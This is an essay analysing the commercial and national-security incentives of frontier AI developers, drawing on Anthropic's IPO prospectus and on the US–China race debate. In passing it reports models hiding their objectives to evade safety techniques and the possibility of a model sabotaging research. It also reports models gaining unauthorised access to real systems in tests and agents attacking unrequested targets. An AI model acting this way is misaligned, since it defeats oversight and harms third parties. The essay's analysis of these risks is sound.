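
A company keeps much of what it earns from releasing a model early but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Let B be the company's gain from the release and S the gain to everyone, including the company. Let L be the most the company can lose in a catastrophe, and H the harm to everyone. A company that cares only about money will release the model if the added probability of catastrophe is below B/L, but the release is worthwhile for society only if that probability is below S/H.

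Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $2 trillion gains $5 billion by releasing a model a few months early, and that its customers gain another $20 billion. A catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, about a year of its economic output.

- The company's limit is 5/2,000, or 0.25%.
- Society's limit is 25/100,000, or 0.025%.

The company would accept ten times as much risk as it should. If the catastrophe were extinction, H would be far larger, while L would still be $2 trillion.

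By the same formula, a company will be too cautious when it could pay for all the harm. H and L would then be equal, but most of the benefit would go to customers, so the company would hold back some useful products. The argument therefore applies to disasters that would cause more harm than the company could pay for. A company can be careful about data leaks and still take too little care to prevent human extinction.

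In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment proof problem": someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Insurance can sometimes help, because an insurer that covered the full harm would charge more for riskier conduct. But Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic incident may be more than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Without such cover, the company would not pay premiums that reflect the full risk it creates.

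Anthropic says it is unclear whether the liability limits in its contracts will hold up, and Franzen notes that some agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain claims. Even under unlimited liability, the company could pay damages only up to the value of what it owns, and after an extinction there would be no court to award them and nobody to receive them.

One objection is that executives and investors would die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a reason for caution that the formula leaves out. But in Binder's model, selfish actors who value their own survival may still accept more risk than is good for humanity. A better objection is that some investors own shares in thousands of companies. In a $100 trillion disaster, a large pension fund would lose far more on its other holdings than on Anthropic, so its financial interests are closer to society's.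 It therefore has good reason to press for caution, if it has some say in the company.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, applies the distinction between private and social cost to the prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). He complains that the prospectus treats job losses, rogue agents and other harms only as possible costs to Anthropic, and he proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about costs to everyone else. His register of AI harms has 103 entries and includes people whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. These harms are small compared with extinction, and Anthropic did not cause all of them. But a public statement like this could show how much of H the company has considered, which a document written for shareholders doesn't have to show.

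### What customers will pay for

Customers have reason to pay for reliability because they notice when a model stops working, leaks a file or invents a legal precedent. Each customer also has reason to leave the prevention of rare disasters to others, since customers cannot see the catastrophes a developer has prevented, and buying from a careful developer would not protect them from extinction caused by a careless one.

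Safety can still help a company win customers. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, an analysis for investors, treats Anthropic's reputation for safety as an advantage with regulated industries. Research that stops an AI agent from deleting a bank's records may also make more capable agents easier to control later, so ordinary customers help fund some of the work relevant to existential risk.

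Customer demand offers much less protection against a model that behaves well in front of customers while concealing other aims. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Buyers who see only good behaviour can't tell which developer has solved this problem, so they can't reward it.

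Some revenue also comes from customers a stricter company would turn away. Dina reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. At the third quarter's sales, that would be roughly $1 billion every three months. Many of these customers may have broken only minor rules, and the company discovers some violations after the customer has paid. Even so, enforcement costs the company revenue, and the people deciding how strict to be can now estimate how much.

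### Contracts that make delay expensive

Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus on 2 November 2026 that it had committed about $895.4 billion to buying or leasing computing power and other infrastructure. Rijo says the spending extends over the next two decades. The total is more than 13 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

One of Anthropic's equipment leases requires about $125.2 billion in rent over five years, or $2.1 billion a month, and some contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Yet 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based sales, which customers can reduce quickly. The company warns that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others and endanger its access to computers, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

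Strictly speaking, a company should not consider rent it owes either way when deciding whether to release a model. Over three months, Anthropic would owe $6.3 billion on that lease whether it released a model or held it back. Holding it back would lose the extra revenue from the model. The fixed commitments still matter because a company that cannot cut its costs can be ruined by a shortfall during a pause that a more flexible company would survive.

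Anthropic is not close to that point. Its third-quarter expenses were about $17.5 billion, so the money it held in June would cover seven quarters at that rate even with no revenue. It could afford to hold back one model for several months while it kept earning revenue from the others. The pressure will grow as more of the long contracts take effect.

The freedom to slow down is expensive too. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. The company had previously underestimated how much computing power it would need, so it probably did not choose short contracts for that freedom. But a developer that did want it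 would have to pay a similar premium, and would look less profitable to its investors.

Some of this money goes to a competitor. SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined the stock market in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. InterCapital, drawing partly on SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic has committed up to $45 billion through May 2029 to use Colossus I and II, data centres that xAI built for its Grok models. Renting a data centre to a rival is better evidence of a company's motives than building one, which fits all of them. A company that wanted above all to understand the universe with its own AI, or to keep powerful AI out of other hands, would have reason to keep scarce computers for itself. But the rent could also pay for xAI's research, so the deal fits both forms of the commercial framing.

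### When AGI was worth $100 billion

The agreement for OpenAI's for-profit company advised early investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It also placed the company's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, and OpenAI capped how much the investors could earn.

These terms loosened OpenAI's duty to investors more explicitly than most companies' terms do. OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation without the caps, and its need for money has grown. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and that he expected its annualised revenue to end the year a little above $20 billion. Parekh expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. Until it publishes a prospectus, its statements about revenue and mission do not carry the same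 legal liability as Anthropic's.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how a limit on commercial use can lead to a dispute about money. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its rights covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and the board of the OpenAI charity would decide when AGI had arrived. This let the charity keep the most powerful systems out of commercial use. But Microsoft would lose access to the most valuable technology once OpenAI declared AGI, so each side had a financial interest in how "AGI" was defined.

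In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would pass it once it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Lawyers had some reason to prefer such a test, since accountants can estimate profits and nobody agrees on how to measure general intelligence. The agreement doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI thought intelligence and profit were the same thing.

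Still, the test was a poor safeguard. The reported definition included nothing about safety, and a system could be capable enough to escape human control long before it could earn $100 billion. A very profitable system might also pose no such danger.

In October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement. Under the new agreement, if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial partner, would have rights to its models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI for financial advantage. But the longer rights removed much of the original protection, because AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models.

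### Automated research as a business plan

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a sceptical close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Many researchers consider this process especially dangerous, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it.

The commercial reasoning applies the dominance doctrine to companies instead of states, holding that the first to automate AI research may get too far ahead for rivals to catch up. To an investor, caution at this stage would therefore look more expensive than caution about an ordinary product.

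The risk section of the prospectus describes the same process as a hazard. Anthropic says its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could sabotage that work or plant flaws in the training of its successors. The company also admits that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

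On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the definition of dramatically AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to its models' capabilities. In a further amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

The statement that Anthropic will fall behind without automated research is better evidence that the company intends to automate research than that its survival depends on doing so. Companies routinely tell investors that failure in any major project could ruin them, because the warning protects them if the project fails. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic treats pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, as something for the whole industry to do together. Investors therefore have little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

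### Whether the company must maximise profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects and against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

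Public benefit corporation status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors' duty to shareholders required them to accept it, even if they thought him unfit to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh the public's interest against the price.

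The difference is smaller in everyday decisions. Courts already give the directors of ordinary companies wide discretion, and a board can nearly always defend safety spending as good for the business in the long run. Public benefit status lets a board openly give up profit for the sake of humanity, but does not require it to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so people harmed by an AI system cannot use it. Gadinis has argued separately, in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

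A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the designation by May 2024, CNBC later reported.

Anthropic's machinery consists mainly of special shares. The company has five classes of stock, which divide votes and profits very differently:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
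| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial interest in the company. The founders can outvote everyone else on the remaining seats. Outside shareholders therefore cannot replace the board, whether they think it is sacrificing profit or want it to be more cautious.

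These arrangements weaken investors' control, but that doesn't by itself make the company safer. The founders of Google and Meta also kept control through special shares, so founders who simply wanted to stay in charge would be about as likely to create Anthropic's Class F share as founders concerned for humanity. The trust is better evidence of such concern, since founders who cared only about wealth and power would have little reason to let outsiders pick most of the board. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders gave up less control than the cover of the prospectus might suggest. He also considers the trust more a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

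Investors can still influence Anthropic, even though nobody could vote the directors out. The company has $895 billion of commitments and may have to raise more money from investors, and it pays many of its staff partly in stock. If the share price fell sharply after a decision to slow down, Anthropic would find it harder to raise capital and keep its researchers.

Anthropic has also promised to put at least 5% of its stock into a fund for the public good, according to Ortutay, and its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 5% would be worth $100 billion. Promises this costly are evidence that the founders want more than personal wealth. They are weaker evidence about the founders' attitude to risk, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares also gains when Anthropic grows. Someone who planned to spend a fortune on the poor could have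 as strong a reason to win the AI race as someone who planned to spend it on themselves.

### What the warnings can prove

Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It does not name these people or give a probability. It presents the danger as conditional on poor safeguards, but concedes elsewhere that its own safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are "incomplete" and that people have got around them.

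Some of the language is legal self-protection, since a shareholder who received a clear warning will find it harder to sue. Anthropic also warns that litigants may use its public statements about AI risk against it. Hubinger's public estimate of more than 10% had made silence especially awkward. The State of AI, a website about the industry, pointed out beforehand that if the company underplayed the danger, the public statements of one of its own senior researchers would contradict it.

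The length of a company's risk section is a poor guide to how worried anyone is. Mills counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's and 15,600 in Meta's. But the one from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400, and nobody expects quantum computers to cause human extinction. Specific admissions are more informative. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one had viewed an individual's personal information.

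The prospectus only partly supports another reading, that the warnings are marketing because a technology that could end the world must be powerful enough to be worth buying. Its opening does promote AI's power, with cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth, but its passages on extinction fit the theory poorly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look more like a normal company. If he is right, marketing to investors made the document less alarming than the public remarks of Anthropic's leaders.

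A company's lawyers would have included the warning about existential risk whether the company was devoted to humanity or to profit, so the warning doesn't show which motive drives Anthropic. The more useful disclosures are that Anthropic owes vast sums for computing power, plans to automate its own research and has limited its shareholders' control.

A prospectus cannot show what the directors will do when safety and profit conflict. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto did not bind anyone. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". If Anthropic's models ever cause a catastrophe, its directors will be unable to tell a court that nobody had warned them, because the company disclosed the risk in its filing.

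## National power and security

The security argument for building advanced AI is about which country will have it first. American company leaders and officials usually make it about China, and it has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. China is close behind and wants to lead.
3. The Chinese Communist Party would misuse that lead, both at home and abroad.
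4. So the United States and its allies must lead.

The conclusion also holds only if the United States could keep its own AI under control and would use its power better than China would, and people seldom state either assumption.

### Why a lead might be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI hedge fund, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected AI systems to speed up AI research from then on. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, and that the leader could defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent without heavy losses.

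How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI capability grows. If capability doubles every T months, a country L months ahead has 2^(L/T) times its rival's capability. With invented numbers, a six-month lead gives a country 1.4 times its rival's capability if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times if it doubles every month. Aschenbrenner's claim is therefore mostly a forecast about recursive self-improvement, because the same lead would matter much less if progress stayed steady.

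Amodei has made a similar case for years. He said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that whoever establishes dominance in AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that democracies could turn their lead into an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the West's position after the Cold War.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, explains why the company fears a Chinese lead in particular. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, but AI could do that work instead. The paper also describes what could have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The Chinese government could have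 used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable system for defence.

Altman argued in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article that the only choice was between democratic and authoritarian AI. He called for better security, many more data centres, and rules set by a US-led coalition. OpenAI needed the data centres anyway, so the article fits the commercial framing about as well as the security one.

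### How much weight leaders put on China

Company leaders disagree about how dangerous China is. *"China must not catch up"* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of a *Guardian* article, describes Amodei as the most outspoken hawk among them. Altman and Zuckerberg treat the rivalry more as a business and economic matter, and Hassabis rarely speaks about China in public.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned about cheap Chinese models, and an OpenAI executive spoke of a "dystopian hellscape". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. He called the models "excellent" and said American companies shouldn't be afraid to use them, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes the split to different fears: Huang and Zuckerberg worry that a few gatekeepers will control AI and weaken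 America, while Amodei worries that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them.

These views match each company's commercial interests, so a leader's opinion about China is weak evidence of motive. Nvidia profits when more people run AI from any country on its chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheaper Chinese rivals. Amodei has said that selling advanced chips to China is "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, sees an opportunity to spread American technology (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025)).

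### What the argument does to risk

For someone who accepts the security argument, going slowly is dangerous too. Suppose that slowing down would reduce the chance of losing control of AI by *a* and raise the chance that a rival gains a decisive lead by *b*. If the rival's dominance would be a fraction *r* as bad as extinction, slowing down is worthwhile when

a > r × b

If slowing down raises the rival's chances of dominance by four percentage points, and that dominance would be half as bad as extinction (*r* = 0.5), then caution has to cut the risk of extinction by at least two points to be worth it. People who think AI would make a dictatorship permanent will put *r* close to 1, while those who expect that later generations could overthrow it will put *r* much lower.

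Amodei gives another reason to fear losing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026). He says that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". If so, a Chinese victory would make loss of control more likely as well as bringing dictatorship. Anthropic's 2028 paper offers some evidence. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But those figures concern misuse by customers and are weak evidence of which country's developers could control a superintelligence. American companies have also had serious incidents.

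The argument also makes regulation look like a disadvantage. Senator Ted Cruz has said that beating China must come before efforts to regulate AI. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) defines it as the belief that faster AI development always does more for national security than oversight does.

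If a national lead in AI is valuable, other kinds of government control become more attractive. A country has reason to stop rivals from stealing its lead, and Amodei has pointed out that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. He and Anthropic also want strict limits on exports of advanced chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these limits as one half of a strategy and expanding computing power at home as the other.

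Companies also want protection from distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* concedes that distillation always leaves the copier behind, but says it still matters because a model can be dangerous without being the best. Leading the race therefore doesn't remove the danger, since a model that can help someone attack a power grid is a threat even if a better one exists elsewhere.

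A company that truly feared a Chinese lead would spend heavily to protect its models from theft, so its security is a useful test of whether it believes the national security argument. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reports that American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state. They would probably need government help, which makes the failure weaker evidence against their sincerity. Still, a country that races ahead with poorly protected models may also advance its rival, which could steal them.

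### How the same argument can support caution

Fear of a rival isn't always a reason to move faster. A government that cares only about national power still has reason to avoid AI that attacks the country's own infrastructure. Accidents also cause delays. Parrack notes that forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and argues that a steadier pace might be no slower overall.

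A lead can also allow time for caution. Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Anthropic therefore presents export controls as a safety measure. In its paper, Anthropic says that closing loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, whereas a close race would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the extra months reduce the risk only if the leader uses them for safety, and the dominance doctrine gives the leader a reason to use them to get further ahead.

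*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes another route, a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". They argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, so each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, and both would hold back. The threat could work only if each side knew roughly how close the other was to superintelligence. Although the threat is meant to prevent war, a mistake could start one.

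Finally, rivals can talk to each other. Amodei told his CFR audience that he supported talks with China but wasn't especially hopeful, because AI had so much economic and military value. He thought a narrow agreement on the danger of AI acting against human interests was possible, particularly if strong evidence of that danger appeared. By September 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, he was proposing that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments to the extent that they could verify compliance.

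Aschenbrenner also wanted an agreement, but only once the United States was clearly going to win. He expected that China would then accept limits in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead might instead convince Beijing that it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report which warned that China might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI projects, before the lead became permanent. *Situational Awareness* itself acknowledges that China might attempt sabotage as a last resort. The months before a decisive victory could be the most dangerous, and a plan that delays negotiation until then would leave the two countries without an agreement during those months.

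### Whether there was a race to begin with

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to AGI between the United States and China began largely as a fiction, because Americans were describing a contest for decisive superiority before there was good evidence that China's government was trying to win one. He accepts that AI might eventually let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects to claiming that China was already pursuing such an advantage, since the claim could provoke the race it describes.

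The history partly supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Leading in AI is a much broader goal than building AGI first. American technology companies soon began to use the rivalry to resist regulation, and Transformer cites Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony as an example.

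Chinese companies are now competing hard, whatever was true in 2017. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that leading Chinese developers want to overtake the United States and regard the fear of losing control as an American problem. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign in July 2026 that Beijing wanted to slow down. This evidence is the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, but it doesn't fully answer him, because *r* and *b* depend mainly on the state, and companies competing for customers and prestige are different from a state mobilising to disarm its opponents.

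American rhetoric also affects people in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his specialised programming skills within a year. Liu says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models without him. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning closely resembles what American developers say about China, though one man's post is not enough to establish what Chinese researchers in general believe.

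International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma: steps that one country takes to defend itself look like aggression to another, which responds in kind. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores this problem. His recent support for coordination with China answers the criticism only in part, because he also demands that America keep its lead.

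### How large the gap is

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down are similarly misreading its capabilities. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* notes that DeepSeek itself acknowledged being behind when it released its V4 model. The estimates vary a great deal with what is being compared:

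| Comparison | Estimated American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, May 2026 | At least several months | Anthropic |
| Best American models and Chinese open models | 3 to 6 months, or about 7 according to the research group Epoch AI | The Cipher Brief |
| Frontier models and distilled rivals | 6 to 9 months | A speaker in Stanford FSI's discussion |
| Performance of leading models | Fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months | Abiri |
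| Computing power of the leading laboratories | About 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |
| Total computing power for AI | About 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 to 1 | Anthropic |

China is a few months behind the US in models and much further behind in computing power. Heim predicted roughly this in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, although he expected Chinese models to catch up completely. The gap in models stays small partly because ideas spread. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that companies in both countries constantly take each other's methods, and that researchers can learn a lot about a rival's AI just by talking to it.

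Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what a "lead" in AI means. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more robots in its factories. He wants people who warn of Chinese domination to name a specific capability and explain why the other side couldn't counter it. A better AI drone pilot, for instance, is of little use to a country that can't build the drones. The Cipher Brief adds that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months gives little advantage on the battlefield.

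Anthropic's paper answers part of this by saying that a government could put a new hacking or targeting capability to use within weeks. It also warns that calling the contest a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. The first point is convincing for cyberattacks, which need little new equipment, but less so for weapons that have to be manufactured. The second weakens the case for haste, because a country that falls a few months behind can recover if the contest goes on indefinitely.

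America's advantage in computing power matters more if AI does the research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes a laboratory about 1.9 times as fast. An American laboratory could therefore give up some of its lead for safety and still keep pace with a Chinese one. Even if the models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. The estimate would be less favourable to the United States if China pooled its computers in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. Anthropic says Chinese companies already train models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

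On these figures, modest safety measures would raise *b* very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety proposals at perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with America's tenfold advantage in computing power. This is a blogger's rough estimate, but it would have to be very wrong for ordinary safety rules to decide the contest. A long American halt while China continued could have a much larger effect.

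### Whether racing makes the winner safer

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of the security argument but reject its conclusion. They define racing as putting speed ahead of everything else to reach AGI first. They argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interests, because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by misaligned AI and a preventive war.

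To someone who favours racing, two countries each get 3 units of benefit if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

The danger of losing control can change this. If a country racing alone has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, worth 0 to everyone, its expected benefit is 4 × (1 − p). Once *p* exceeds 25%, that is less than the 3 it would get if both countries held back, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same. But if the rival is certain to race, holding back still brings nothing and racing may bring something. The units are only illustrative, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say of their own table, but the example shows why it matters so much whether each side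 can check what the other is doing. The two philosophers conclude that countries should try to shape their rival's expectations, through cooperation and perhaps careful deterrence, instead of assuming the worst.

Supporters of racing can object that nobody yet knows how to verify an international deal to limit AI development, and that AI research is easier to hide than a missile silo. This is a serious difficulty, but it is also a reason to spend money on verification now, and it doesn't justify dropping safety rules at home.

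Abiri disputes that last step. He argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to hacking and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons in the medium term, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. He also argues that leads are too short-lived to be worth the sacrifice, and that good rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. The point about innovation is the weakest, because much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation, and a rule that delayed every new model by a year would surely slow companies down. But his case requires only that some safeguards protect the country that adopts them, whatever its rival does. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA makes an attack on Americans harder even if China never does the same.

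Bauschard finds it contradictory that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. This criticism is too strong, because Amodei does say that Chinese projects would run alignment risks. It applies more to anyone who wants America to race but has no plan for keeping control of AI.

Amodei has called for "guardrails for everyone", including laws to protect civil liberties in democracies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won the race could be sure of its own internal stability. An American government that could disarm every other country might also be able to ignore its own courts and voters, and most of the world's people cannot vote in American or Chinese elections.

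## The claim that a careful developer must stay in front

The reasoning that makes Americans want advanced AI before China has it also makes one American company want it before another. This participation argument has three premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any single developer does.
2. Developers differ in how careful they are, or in what they would do with the power.
3. A developer in front can influence how others build AI and what happens when it arrives.

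Supporters of this argument conclude that a careful developer should build powerful AI and try to stay in front. Their conclusion also depends on a claim they seldom spell out, that the developer's influence removes more danger than its presence adds. An extra competitor can make everyone hurry, so even a sincerely careful company could leave the world worse off.

Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons why such research might depend on the most capable models: findings from weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones, and very capable AI could do some of the research itself. Both are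 reasons to have access to frontier models, but a developer a few months behind the leader would have nearly as much to study.

### Companies founded out of distrust

When DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, there was no leading AGI developer for its founders to distrust. They did worry about the dangers of AGI, and they asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. With Google's money, DeepMind became the leader that others feared. Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 partly to keep Google from controlling AGI, as their emails later showed. In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

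Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Many OpenAI employees took this as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, incorporated xAI in March 2023 and presented it as a truth-seeking alternative to OpenAI and Google. That month he also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

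In *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026), the essayist Karl Herbst concludes that the companies race out of fear, nearly always of each other, and that each chief executive "thinks he's the safe pair of hands". But these people also fell out over things other than safety. A *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima reports that Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI after struggles over power and credit. Ambitious people leave leading companies to start rivals in every industry, so the founding stories are weak evidence that fear of a careless leader was the main reason for starting these companies.

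### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its intended effect on competitors the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) explains how it should work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract skilled people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar ones, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. If all this works, the total risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

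Amodei is most concrete about recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible because researchers are scarce and expensive. It works best for practices that researchers can see and care about, and it depends on candidates having several offers.

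Amodei stresses that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also admits to a "real tension" between two effects of leading: a leading company can push others harder to improve, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This weakens the case for staying in front. If a company in third place could still attract researchers and publish its methods, Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence of first place justifies speeding up the field.

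The best evidence that rivals copy safety practices is the spread of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. Reviewing the policy two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies had installed filters like its own against bioweapons requests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and add that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

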